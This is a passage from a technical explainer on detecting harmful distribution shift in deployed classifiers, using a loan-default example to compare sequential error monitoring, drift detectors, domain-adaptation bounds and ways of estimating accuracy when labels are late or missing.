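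2. As outcomes arrive, it calculates the classifier's average error on all new loans so far, and a lower bound L on the true value of that average. L must be valid at every moment, which means that the chance of it ever being too high is at most δ_T.
3. It raises an alarm as soon as L > U + ε, where ε is the tolerance.

A simple choice for the upper bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any measure of error between 0 and 1:

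U = R̂ + √(ln(1/δ_S)/(2n))

where δ_S is the chance that U is too low. If the true running error never exceeds the normal error by more than ε, a false alarm can occur only if U is too low or L is too high at some point. The chance of ever raising one is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T, for example 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%.

The running error is the average of the expected errors at each step since launch, so it can change over time without invalidating the guarantee. The method requires cases to be independent, and repeat customers would violate this requirement. The loss must also have a known maximum, so the lender can measure losses in money only if they are capped. The lender can set a relative tolerance, such as a rise of half the baseline error, or a fixed limit, such as 80% accuracy.

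A valid lower bound can be built by spreading δ_T over all future checks, as in the series for weekly tests. After t loans, this gives

L = average error − √(ln(π²t²/(6δ_T))/(2t))

The bound is wider than necessary because it ignores the overlap between the checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas get tighter bounds from a method based on betting. Suppose the lender wants to know whether the error is above 15%. It starts with imaginary capital of 1 and, after each loan, multiplies it by

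1 + λ(Z − 0.15)

Z is 1 if the classifier made a mistake and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 1, each mistake multiplies the capital by 1.85 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.85. If the true error is 15%, these factors average 1, so the bet is fair. Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair and unfavourable bets, implies that the capital then has at most a one-in-forty chance of ever reaching 40. If it does reach 40, the lender can reject an error of 15% or less at the 2.5% level. The lender repeats the calculation for other possible errors, and L is the lowest one it hasn't rejected.

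If the true error is 30%, this bet typically brings the capital to 40 after about 50 loans. If the error is 20%, the same bet is too large and usually loses capital. A smaller bet, with λ = 0.4, typically reaches 40 after about 400 loans. The lender doesn't know the true error, so the method sets each bet from the results so far. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also uses betting to monitor a deployed model while controlling false alarms.

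The betting bound assumes that all new loans have the same expected error. If the expected error may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas use an empirical-Bernstein bound, which adapts to the variance of the observed errors and remains valid for a running average that changes over time. In their simulations, the betting bound was tighter only for small samples, so the lender may lose little by using the more general empirical-Bernstein bound.

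Uncertainty about the baseline can cause much of the delay. With 1,000 held-out cases, the upper bound on the baseline error in the simulations was about 2.5 points above the measured error. A lender with a measured error of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points would therefore have to show that the new error exceeds 17.5% rather than 15%. If the error is 20% from launch, the betting test would need about 1,770 loans instead of 400 to detect the increase, even with the best fixed bet. The lender can shorten this delay by holding out more loans before launch.

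MAPIE, a free software library, implements this kind of monitoring. The method needs labels for at least some new cases, but *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* extends it to settings where labels are scarce.

### The cost of averaging over the whole past

An average that starts at launch responds slowly to later changes. Suppose the classifier has processed 1,000 loans at its normal error of 10%, and the error then jumps to 20%. After 1,000 more loans, the average is only 15%. The rise of 10 points must therefore last for another 1,000 loans before the running error exceeds a tolerance of 5 points. In general, after n normal loans, this takes

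n × tolerance/(rise − tolerance)

further loans. After 10,000 normal loans it would take another 10,000. A smaller rise of 6 points would need 5,000 loans after only 1,000 normal ones. With the alarm threshold at 17.5% because of the uncertain baseline, even the 10-point rise would need 3,000, and the margin in L would add to the delay.

More efficient statistics can't remove this delay, because an alarm is false under the method's definition if the running error is still within the tolerance, even if the current error has doubled. To avoid the delay, the lender has to monitor something other than the running error.

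The lender could average the error over only the last 500 loans. After a jump from 10% to 20%, that average would typically pass 15% within 250 loans, however long the classifier had been running. But each new window could cause a false alarm by chance, and a single test's guarantee against false alarms doesn't cover all the windows together. Even if the lender starts a new sequential test only once a year, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, it could have a 40% chance of at least one in ten normal years.

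A more systematic approach is to start a new sequential test at every step, keep the earlier ones running, and raise an alarm when any of them does. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a result from Lorden (1971) showing that the average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ steps. This guarantee is much weaker than a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm. With δ at 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 steps, or 20 loans if each step is one loan.

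To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 loans between false alarms, the lender has to set δ to 0.01%. In the betting version, the capital must then reach 10,000 instead of 20, which takes only about three times as long because capital grows exponentially when the error is high. With a threshold of 15% and the best fixed bet, each tenfold increase in the guaranteed average adds about 30 loans to the detection delay if the error rises to 30%, but about 255 if it rises to 20%. A lender that cares mainly about large rises can therefore make false alarms rare with little added delay, but one that wants to detect small rises quickly has to accept more false alarms.

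*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) calculates one range of plausible errors from the start of the data forwards and another from the newest case backwards, and signals a change if they don't overlap. For harmful shifts, the expected delay before detection is shorter when the expected loss has risen more.

### Abrupt and gradual changes

The delays so far are for a sudden jump in error, but the error may also rise slowly, for example if inflation makes old income figures less informative. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* calls such a continuous change "incremental" and uses "gradual" for a transition in which the new pattern increasingly replaces the old one. According to *Automatic Learning to Detect Concept Drift* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the error rate fluctuates for a while during a gradual change and climbs steadily during an incremental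 one.

The table compares two sudden jumps from 10% to 20% with a steady rise over the same range during the first 20,000 loans. The figures come from the formulas above and assume the error is always at its expected value, so actual delays would vary by chance. The last two rows also assume an exact baseline and add no margin for chance.

| Loans from the start of the change until ... | Jump after 1,000 normal loans | Jump after 10,000 normal loans | Steady rise |
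|---|---|---|---|
| DDM reaches its drift level | 240 | 640 | 9,500 |
| ADWIN makes a cut (δ = 5%) | 1,600 | 730 | 16,500 |
| The average since launch exceeds 15% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| The average of the last 500 loans exceeds 15% | 250 | 250 | 10,250 |

DDM has short delays partly because it controls false alarms less tightly, so they don't make it the best choice. In the steady rise, the current error is about 15% when DDM reaches its drift level and about 18% when ADWIN makes its first cut. By the time the average since launch exceeds 15%, the current error has reached 20%.

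A detector's behavior after an alarm matters as much as its delay. DDM starts a new record, and if the lender keeps the old classifier, the new p_min will be about 15% instead of 10%. ADWIN keeps dropping old loans as the error climbs, so its window eventually contains none from the period when the error was near 10%. A lender that dismisses each alarm as a small change could let the error double without comparing it with the original level.

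DDM and ADWIN also take their baseline from the monitored stream, not from cross-validation. If a classifier with an expected error of 10% has a constant error of 16% from its first day in use, there is no change for either method to detect. Yu and colleagues note that detectors which need an initial window to collect basic statistics can't detect a change within that window. Sequential risk monitoring takes its baseline from held-out old data, so it can detect a classifier that performs badly from the start.

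Podkopaev and Ramdas show the problem with a baseline that adapts to new cases, using conformal test martingales, which test whether each new case looks unusual compared with the cases so far. They simulated a classifier whose error depended on how common one class was. That class made up 25% of the original data. When it made up 75% from the first monitored case, the method couldn't detect the shift, because all the cases it compared came from the same distribution.

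They also raised the class's share by 5 points after every 75 cases. A rise from 10% to 45% did the classifier little harm, but a rise from 50% to 85% was harmful. The betting capital behaved similarly in both tests. The capital can also start to fall after a shift, as the changed data become what the researchers call the "new normal".

A fixed baseline from before launch avoids this problem, just as a fixed reference sample does when the lender compares applications. The lender can compare the baseline with the average error on its last 500 loans, which responds faster than an average over all loans since launch. The lender still has to allow for repeated testing, for instance by choosing the threshold so that false alarms are, on average, several years apart.

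## Which shifts does each family miss?

A classifier's total error is an average over its inputs. If r(x) is the probability that the classifier misjudges a case with input x, then

total error = sum of P(x) × r(x), over all inputs x

Comparing inputs can reveal only a change in P(x), while monitoring error can reveal only a change in the classifier's overall error. Each family therefore misses some shifts that the other detects, and both miss a few.

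Suppose a classifier has one input with two equally common values, A and B, and is wrong 10% of the time on each. Its total error is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 10% = 10%.

If the error at A rises to 50%, the total error rises to 30%. Because A and B are as common as before, a test that compares only inputs will miss the change even with a million cases. Error monitoring has about an 80% chance of detecting it with 25 labelled cases.

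Now suppose the error stays at 10% for both values, but A grows to 90% of cases. An input test on 50 new cases will almost always detect this, but the total error is still 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 10% = 10%. A change in the mix of cases can affect the total only if the classifier does better on some inputs than on others. The lender's new broker raised the error because the one-fact rule is wrong about 40% of applicants with a missed payment and only 10% of the rest.

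In a third case, the error at A rises from 5% to 15% while the error at B falls from 15% to 5%. The overall error stays at 10% and the inputs don't change, so both families miss the shift.

A classifier's error rate can also stay the same when one kind of mistake becomes more common and another becomes less common. Suppose the lender's classifier used to miss 40 defaults and reject 60 good borrowers in every 1,000 cases, and now misses 60 and rejects 40. Its error is still 10%, but if a missed default costs five times as much as a rejected good borrower, its mistakes now cost nearly a third more. A lender that cares about this cost should track it directly, since the error rate won't show the change.

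### How much of a rise comes from the applicants?

When the total error has risen, the formula can also help explain why. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides the rise into one part due to P(X) and another due to P(Y|X). It compares the old and new errors on a shared mix of inputs, limited to the kinds of cases that occur in both periods.

In the recession, the share of applicants with a missed payment rose from 20% to 30%. The one-fact rule's error fell from 40% to 20% for these applicants, because more of them defaulted as predicted, and rose from 10% to about 23% for the others. If the shared mix has 25% with a missed payment, the calculation has three steps:

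1. With the old errors, moving from the old mix to the shared mix raises the total from 16% to 17.5%.
2. With the shared mix, replacing the old errors with the new ones raises it to 22.1%.
3. With the new errors, moving from the shared mix to the new mix lowers it to 22%.

The change in applicants accounts for 1.4 points of the rise (steps 1 and 3), and the changed relation between applications and defaults for 4.6. This split depends on the shared mix, so the lender should state which mix it used. With the new mix, each part is 3 points. With the old mix, the changed relation accounts for 6.3 points and the change in applicants for −0.3. The lender also needs outcomes for new loans, so this method can explain an error alarm but can't replace one.

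### When a better classifier becomes possible

A classifier can become outdated without making more mistakes. In *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019), Hinder, Artelt and Hammer constructed two clusters of points with different majority classes and fitted a linear classifier to separate them. They then moved all the points of one class parallel to the classifier's boundary. No point crossed the boundary, so the error stayed the same. But the classes had moved apart, so a retrained classifier could have approached perfect accuracy.

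Something similar could happen to the lender. Suppose nobody used to ask for more than 20,000. Now, among applicants with a clean record, 60 of the 80 defaulters and 10 of the 720 repayers ask for more. The one-fact rule ignores loan size, so its error is still 16%. A rule that also predicted default for loans over 20,000 would have an error of only 11%. Comparing loan sizes can reveal this opportunity, which monitoring the old rule's error would miss.

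Hinder and colleagues constructed a shift that changes the labels but not the inputs. They placed the points on a symmetrical cross, with one class on each diagonal, and then swapped the two classes' labels. They used this example against detectors that check only averages, variances or single features, but no comparison of inputs alone can detect the shift. A classifier that was right about nearly every point is now wrong about nearly every point, so error monitoring would detect the change immediately.

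A rise in error doesn't prove that retraining will help, either. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift* that a fixed model's error can change while the best possible model stays the same. This happened with the lender's new broker.

Hinder and colleagues conclude that a change in P(X) alone doesn't call for a new decision tree or nearest-neighbour model, because one such model can do well both before and after the change. The change can call for a new linear regression model or support vector machine. For example, the best straight line through a curved relation depends on where most of the cases lie.

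### Small groups

A large rise in error for a small group barely changes the overall error rate. Suppose 5% of the lender's loans go to self-employed borrowers, and the classifier's error rate for them rises from 10% to 40%. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 11.5%. The lender would need about 2,580 new loans to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the 5% significance level, even if it knew the original error rate exactly.

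If the lender tested the self-employed separately, it would need only 13 of their loans, which would arrive among about 260 loans in total. If it tested ten groups, it would have to correct for the number of tests, but with a Bonferroni correction it would still need only 22 loans from the affected group. The main difficulty is choosing the groups, because the lender may not think to test the one that changes.

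Aguiar and Cano (2023), in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, measured how much harder a change is to detect when it affects only some cases. They tested nine detectors that monitor a classifier's error, using simulated data streams that each had one change at a known time. ADWIN detected 22% of changes to part of one class, 39% of changes to a whole class, and 43% of changes to several whole classes. The Page-Hinkley test, which adds up deviations from the average error, detected 64%, 76% and 76%, respectively.

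Only 5% to 8% of ADWIN's alarms in these experiments were correct, so it may have detected some changes by chance. DDM detected about 5% to 6% of changes of every kind, which is too few to tell whether the extent of a change affected its detection rate. The results for ADWIN and Page-Hinkley are consistent with the fact that a change in a small part of the data has a smaller effect on the average.

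### What a small distance between inputs guarantees

If the new inputs resemble the old ones, it seems natural to expect a similar error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how far this is justified. They consider a class of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and prove that for every classifier in it

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½ × distance + λ

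Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of the old applications and some share of the new ones. The distance is twice the largest difference between these two shares across all pairs of classifiers. The lender doesn't need outcomes to calculate it, and can approximate it with a domain classifier.

λ is the lowest combined error, old plus new, that any single classifier in the class can achieve. Calculating it requires labels for the new data.

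The proof compares the lender's classifier with a reference classifier, the one that achieves λ. On new data, the lender's classifier can be wrong only where the reference is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new data exceeds the rate on old data by at most half the distance. On old data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these limits gives the bound.

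The table applies it to rules that use only missed payments. "Mortgage rates" refers to the earlier example where defaults rose among people with a clean record but the applications stayed the same.

| | Error on old loans | Half the distance | λ | Upper limit | Actual new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 16% | 0% | 32% | 48% | 16% |
| New broker | 16% | 10% | 35% | 61% | 19% |
| Recession | 16% | 10% | 38% | 64% | 22% |
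| Mortgage rates | 16% | 0% | 40% | 56% | 24% |

The mortgage rates cause the largest rise in error, but the distance for them is zero, so λ has to account for the whole rise. The distance is also the same for the broker and the recession.

The limits are far above the actual errors, partly because λ counts the unavoidable mistakes in both periods. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) calls the bound very conservative in many cases for this reason, and says λ is usually intractable to compute. The paper replaces λ with the distance between the best labelling rules for the old and new data. Ben-David and colleagues also prove a simpler bound of this kind, which gives 36% for the broker and exactly 16% when nothing changes. But measuring how far the labelling rules differ also requires new labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) says bounds of this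 type inevitably include other terms besides the distance between inputs.

The full bound also has a term for sampling error, which makes the bound too loose for a lender to use in setting an alarm threshold. For linear classifiers with twenty features, at 95% confidence, the term adds more than 300 percentage points with 500 applications in each sample and still about 10 points with a million.

If the lender has good reason to believe that a single classifier could do well on both old and new data, a small distance between them limits how much worse its own classifier can get. That assumption is plausible for a spam filter whose new users agree with the old ones about what counts as spam, but much less plausible for loans in a changing economy. A large distance doesn't show that the error has risen, because the bound gives only an upper limit. Hinder and colleagues note that distances of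 this kind describe the worst case and can be large even if a shift doesn't affect the boundary between classes.

λ is still needed even if we assume covariate shift. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with evenly spaced points on a line. The old cases lie on odd-numbered points and belong to class 0, while the new cases lie on even-numbered points and belong to class 1. Each classifier predicts 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The classifier that fits the old cases perfectly is wrong about nearly all the new ones.

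Finer spacing can make the distance between the old and new inputs arbitrarily small. P(Y|X) also stays the same, in the technical sense that no input appears in both periods with different labels. Real data rarely look like this, but the example shows that covariate shift and a small distance don't by themselves guarantee that a classifier will work on the new data. Ben-David and colleagues prove that this is true of any learning method without labels for the new data. They also show that weighting the old cases to match the new inputs can greatly improve a classifier in one problem and make it much worse in another, even though the available data look the same in both.

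### Detectable and harmful shifts in chest X-rays

A shift is detectable if a test can distinguish it from chance, and harmful if it raises the classifier's error on a stated measure by more than a stated tolerance. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (October 2026), Badea, Rotaru and colleagues report an experiment that separates the two. They ran two public neural networks that detect diseases in chest X-rays on images from a collection that neither network had learned from. They measured performance on five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

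Each network turns an X-ray into 1,024 internal numbers, and its last layer calculates each output as a weighted sum of these numbers. Some changes to the internal numbers cancel out in every sum. For example, if a credit score is a borrower's debts minus half of their income, adding 1,000 to everyone's debts and 2,000 to everyone's income leaves every score the same. The researchers calculated a change of this kind for each network and applied it at three strengths. None of the 18 outputs changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

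They then ran two MMD tests, each comparing 200 cases from before the change with 200 from after it. The first used the network's internal numbers, reduced to 64 per case by principal component analysis, and detected a shift in all six comparisons. The second used the network's outputs for the five findings and detected no shift in any of them. The first test's alarms were correct, because the internal numbers had changed, but the change could not have affected any diagnosis. It was also about as large as the changes caused by many ordinary alterations to the images.

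The internal test could also miss a shift. When the researchers chose a change that the 64-number summary didn't capture, the test raised no alarm in six attempts.

The main experiment altered the X-rays themselves in ten ways, such as blurring, rotating, brightening or covering the centre of the image, each at three strengths, for a total of 30 conditions. Across both networks, the internal test detected a shift in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. False alarms cannot explain the gap, because both tests raised them in only 3% to 7% of windows of unaltered images. In a typical condition, about 87% of the change in the internal numbers, measured by squared distance, had no effect on the last layer's outputs for the five findings.

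The researchers also tested whether the size of a signal could predict the harm. They measured harm mainly by the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a disease and the outcome (1 if present, 0 if absent). For each signal, they fitted a simple formula to nine kinds of alteration in one network, then predicted the harm from the tenth kind in the other network. The table compares the errors of these predictions with those from always guessing the average harm. A value below 1 means the signal did better than the guess.

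| Signal | Rise in Brier score | Fall in AUC | Fall in F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the average predicted probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD on the predicted probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MMD on the summary of internal numbers | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The change in average probabilities was the best predictor for the Brier score, but it was worse than guessing for AUC and the F1 score. Part of its success is unsurprising, because the Brier score is calculated from the predicted probabilities. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a network ranks patients with a disease above those without it. The F1 score measures how well the network identifies the patients with a disease at a fixed threshold.

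Three output signals, including the first two in the table, predicted the Brier score significantly better than guessing, but the signals from the internal numbers did not. The results for AUC and F1 are weak evidence that internal numbers predict a fall in AUC better than outputs do, because they come from a later analysis without significance tests and 0.57 is hardly different from 0.59.

The two networks were also poor classifiers on these images. Their AUCs, averaged over the five findings, were 0.733 and 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Badea and colleagues had set a minimum of 0.75 in advance. They disclosed that both networks fell short, but kept them and narrowed their claims. The cancelling change follows from the algebra of the last layer, so it doesn't depend on accuracy, but the predictions of harm might differ for better networks.

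In a follow-up with two other networks, whose AUCs were 0.765 and 0.772, the internal test again detected the cancelling change more often than the output test, in 57 of 60 altered sets compared with 36. Unlike in the main experiment, the internal signals predicted the Brier score better than guessing, though not as well as the change in average probabilities did, so their failure in the main experiment may not be general. All the alterations were artificial, so neither experiment shows what would happen with a new hospital or a different population of patients.

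### Are input alarms useless?

The chest X-ray results show that an input alarm by itself is poor evidence of harm. In some conditions, the networks' predicted probabilities even matched the actual disease rates better than before. A hospital that retrained after every input alarm would waste time and might replace a working model.

Input alarms are still useful because they can arrive much earlier than an error alarm. The lender can test new applications within days but waits months for their outcomes. If the new broker's clients are riskier, an input test could alert the lender before it grants thousands more of these loans. An input test gives no warning when the applications stay the same, as in the mortgage-rate example.

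Input tests are also better at locating causes. A KS statistic close to 1 for income points to the web form that asks for monthly instead of yearly figures, while a rise in error from 10% to 13% doesn't show what went wrong. Locating the cause is harder when features are correlated. In Cieslak and Chawla's satellite data, a bias in one feature made most of the others fail the test too.

In some applications, the operator wants to know about the change in the data itself. In their 2024 survey, Hinder and colleagues give the example of monitoring water pipes for leaks. They argue that error-based detection is typically unsuitable for this kind of monitoring, because the link between a model's error and a change in the data depends heavily on the types of model and change. For a lender that only wants to know whether its classifier still works, error is the more direct measure.

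Badea and colleagues draw a similar distinction. If the internal numbers change but the outputs don't, they recommend checking the scanners, the image processing and the source of the data. They would not withdraw the model without further evidence, such as a change in its outputs or a rise in error on labelled cases.

Testing only the classifier's outputs would avoid many alarms about harmless shifts, but it would also miss some shifts worth knowing about. In the 2019 example, points move parallel to a linear boundary, so their distances from it and the classifier's scores don't change. Neither an output test nor error monitoring would reveal that a much better classifier had become possible.

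## What can be done when labels are late, scarce or missing?

Monitoring a classifier's error requires outcomes, and so far we have assumed the lender has them for every new loan. In practice, outcomes arrive late, some never arrive, and the lender's own decisions can change them. All three problems distort the measured error.

### Late outcomes

One engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) complained that feedback was always at least two weeks late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) says that observation periods of 120 days or more are common for payment fraud. A lender may have to wait a year for labels.

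The wait for labels adds to the detector's own delay. If the lender grants 50 loans a day and learns their outcomes after six months, it will grant about 9,000 loans in a changed economy before it sees the first outcome from one of them. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a detector that signals when a model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) drops by more than 5%. With immediate labels, it signalled soon after the model began to deteriorate. With labels delayed by one month, or 18 steps, it never signalled during the 20-step simulation, which is unsurprising because almost no labels had arrived by the end.

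Using each outcome as soon as it arrives distorts the measured error, because defaults become known before repayments. Suppose loans run for a year and half of the eventual defaults occur in the first six months. Among the 1,000 borrowers in the original example, these early defaulters would be 60 borrowers with a missed payment and 40 with a clean record. The one-fact rule is right about the 60 and wrong about the 40, so after six months its error on the loans with known outcomes is 40%, compared with 16% on all 1,000 loans. If the lender counts every other loan as repaid, the rule appears to be wrong about 140 borrowers with a missed payment and 40 without one, or 18% of all borrowers.

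The lender can avoid this bias by judging all loans at the same age. If the old loans also had an apparent error of 18% after six months, then 18% is the right baseline for new loans at that age. This works as long as the timing of defaults doesn't change.

Delays can also differ between groups. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) gives the example of a power cut that stops taxis in one neighbourhood from uploading their data, which would leave that neighbourhood out of the latest accuracy figures. If the lender updates its classifier while waiting for labels, it should also store each original prediction. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) scores every case by the prediction made when the case arrived, because a later version of the model may have learned from other outcomes.

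### Refused applicants

A lender that refuses applicants because its classifier predicts they will default never learns whether they would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls this decision-dependent censoring, because the model's prediction affects whether a label arrives.

If the lender refuses everyone with a missed payment, it sees outcomes only for applicants with a clean record. The one-fact rule misclassifies 10% of them, compared with 16% of all applicants. In the recession, the measured error rises by about 13 percentage points, to about 23%, while the error for all applicants rises by only 6 points, to 22%.

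Some changes don't affect the measured error at all. For example, a debt-advice scheme might cut the default rate among applicants with a missed payment from 60% to 30%. The rule would then be wrong about 70% of them, and its total error would be 22%. But the measured error would stay at 10%, and the lender would keep refusing these applicants, most of whom would have repaid.

The lender can measure the full error by granting loans to a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it accepts 5% of them, it should count the outcome of each of these loans 20 times. With 1,000 applicants a month, 200 of whom it would normally refuse, the lender makes ten extra loans, and about six of them will default. These defaults make the estimate expensive, and it takes many months to become precise.

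### Predictions that change the outcome

The lender's response to a prediction can make the prediction wrong. Suppose the lender accepts the 200 borrowers with a missed payment but gives them smaller instalments, which prevents half of their 120 defaults. The rule is now wrong about 140 of them, and its total error rises from 16% to 22%, as it did in the recession. But the rule is still as good as before at identifying borrowers who would default without help.

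The opposite can happen if the lender charges these borrowers more interest. If the higher payments push another 30 of them into default, the rule's error falls to 13%, because the lender has made some of the rule's forecasts come true. To measure the forecasts' accuracy without this effect, the lender has to give a random group of borrowers the standard terms, whatever the rule predicts.

### Why new inputs alone cannot reveal the error

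Estimating the error from new applications alone would be useful, since outcomes are slow and expensive to get. The lender could try this by weighting its old loans to match the new applications, as it did to correct the cross-validation baseline.

The table shows what this gives for the one-fact rule.

| | Estimate assuming covariate shift | Estimate assuming label shift | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
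| No shift | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| New broker | 19% | 22% | 19% |
| Recession | 19% | 22% | 22% |
| Mortgage rates | 16% | 16% | 24% |

Each estimate is right when its assumption holds, but we can't tell from the new applications which assumption holds, and neither does for the mortgage rates.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new cases can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift determine P(Y|X) for those cases. This is true even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs.

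An example shows why. Imagine a method that could tell the lender the error of any rule. In the recession, it would give 22% for the one-fact rule and 40% for a rule that predicts repayment for everyone. The two rules differ only on the 30% of applicants with a missed payment. If p is their default rate, then

0.40 − 0.22 = 0.30 × (p − (1 − p))

and p is 80%. The method would have revealed a default rate that the applications don't contain. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. All label-free methods therefore depend on an assumption about P(Y|X), even if their users never state it.

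### When the records change but the people don't

Weighting can also fail when the population stays the same and only its records change. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. They simulated a rise in the number of less active users, then a failed data join, in which the system couldn't match a random half of users to their listening records and set their activity to zero.

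They estimated the model's F1 score in two ways. Importance weighting gives more weight to old users whose records resemble the new ones, so it assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs each new record with a similar old one and reuses the old label, so it assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes haven't. The table gives the mean absolute error of each estimate over 30 simulations, and the error from assuming that the F1 score hadn't changed.

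| | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More users with low activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

A simpler, invented example shows where these errors come from. Of 1,000 subscribers, 200 are inactive, and 60% of them leave. The other 800 are active, and 10% of them leave. A model predicts that every inactive subscriber will leave and every active one will stay. Its F1 score is twice the number of correctly predicted departures divided by the sum of predicted and actual departures, which is 2 × 120/(200 + 200) = 0.60.

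Now suppose 600 records show no activity. If 400 more people have stopped listening and leave as often as other inactive users, the model correctly predicts 360 of 400 departures, and its F1 score is 0.72. If the 400 are active users whose records were lost, there are still 200 departures, of which the model correctly predicts 160, and its F1 score is 0.40. Importance weighting estimates 0.72 in both cases because it assumes that 60% of people with inactive records will leave, while optimal transport estimates 0.40 in both because it keeps the old outcomes.

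The records can't show which answer is right, but the data pipeline may have logged whether each join succeeded. Leest and colleagues use such logs to test the model in four steps:

1. They identify the fault and how many new records it affects.
2. They introduce the same fault, at the same rate, into old records with known outcomes.
3. They weight the old records to match the new population, using only data that the fault didn't affect.
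4. They run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

To estimate the benefit of repairing one fault, they repeat the test without that fault and compare the two results.

They evaluated the method by adding simulated faults to real datasets. When churn data had missing values, the combined method's F1 estimates had an average error of 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting, 0.157 for optimal transport and 0.112 for assuming no change. For loan defaults with missing values, the combined method gave the best estimates of accuracy and AUC, but assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score. The main experiments assumed that engineers had correctly identified every fault.

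The researchers then simulated twelve weeks of monitoring in which labels arrived after 37 days. In week 6, a join failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped little. A change in how the system coded payment methods did more harm, so the size of a fault was a poor guide to what needed repair. In week 8, the churn rate nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show the drop. The researchers did not establish the cause, but a change in P(Y|X) would produce such an error because the method takes its outcomes from the old data.

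### Reading accuracy from the model's confidence

A classifier's predicted probabilities can also provide an estimate of its accuracy. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the borrowers to whom it gives a 60% chance of default do default. A calibrated classifier's average confidence, meaning the average probability it gives to the class it predicts, equals its accuracy. If the one-fact rule is 60% confident about the 20% of borrowers with a missed payment and 90% confident about the rest, its average confidence is 84%, which matches its accuracy of 84% (an error of 16%).

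The NannyML library includes an estimator of this kind. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that the estimator typically overestimates performance when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. For instance, if mortgage rates rose, the rule's average confidence would still be 84%, but its accuracy would be 76%.

Neural networks are often badly calibrated on new kinds of data, so Garg and colleagues propose a method that depends less on the exact probabilities. Suppose a lender's classifier is wrong about 100 of 1,000 held-out old loans. The lender finds the confidence threshold that exactly 100 of these loans fall below, say 62%. If 170 of 1,000 new applications fall below 62%, the estimated error is 17%. This estimate is correct if the number of applications below the threshold equals the number the classifier gets wrong, even if they aren't the same applications.

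Garg and colleagues compared this method with several others on images and text. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy after they recalibrated each network on old data. "Disagreement" estimates the error from how often two networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, give different answers.

| | Average confidence | Importance weighting | Disagreement | Confidence threshold |
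|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews, natural shifts | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, kinds seen in training | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds within known classes | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

The threshold method was the most accurate in all four cases, but its estimates for new kinds of living things were off by 11 points. If a network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar species, the number of low-confidence cases no longer matches the number of mistakes. Garg and colleagues also construct an example in which the method overestimates accuracy when the most clear-cut cases disappear from the new data.

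### Training models to disagree

Instead of estimating the error, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, test whether the old data still determine how to classify the new cases. If another classifier can fit the old data equally well but give different answers for the new cases, the deployed classifier's answers for them are less trustworthy. Their test, called the Detectron, works as follows:

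1. It trains a classifier of the same type as the deployed one to agree with the known labels on the old data and to disagree with the deployed classifier on the new cases.
2. It trains up to four more, each on the new cases where no earlier one has managed to disagree.
3. It records the share of new cases on which at least one of these classifiers disagrees with the deployed one.
4. It repeats the procedure 100 times with unseen old cases in place of the new ones, and signals a shift if the new cases produce more disagreement than 95% of these runs.

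Agreement on the old data has to take priority, or the classifiers could disagree about anything. With 50 new cases, each disagreement therefore has a weight of 1/51, so all 50 together count for less than one old case.

The test needs very few new cases. Ginsberg and colleagues also tried a version that compares how uncertain the combined classifiers are about new and old cases. On tissue images from different hospitals, this version detected the shift 97% of the time with ten images, compared with 42% for the best competing method. On records of heart patients from different countries, it detected the shift 45% of the time with ten patients, 88% with 20 and 100% with 50, compared with 15%, 51% and 98% for a domain classifier.

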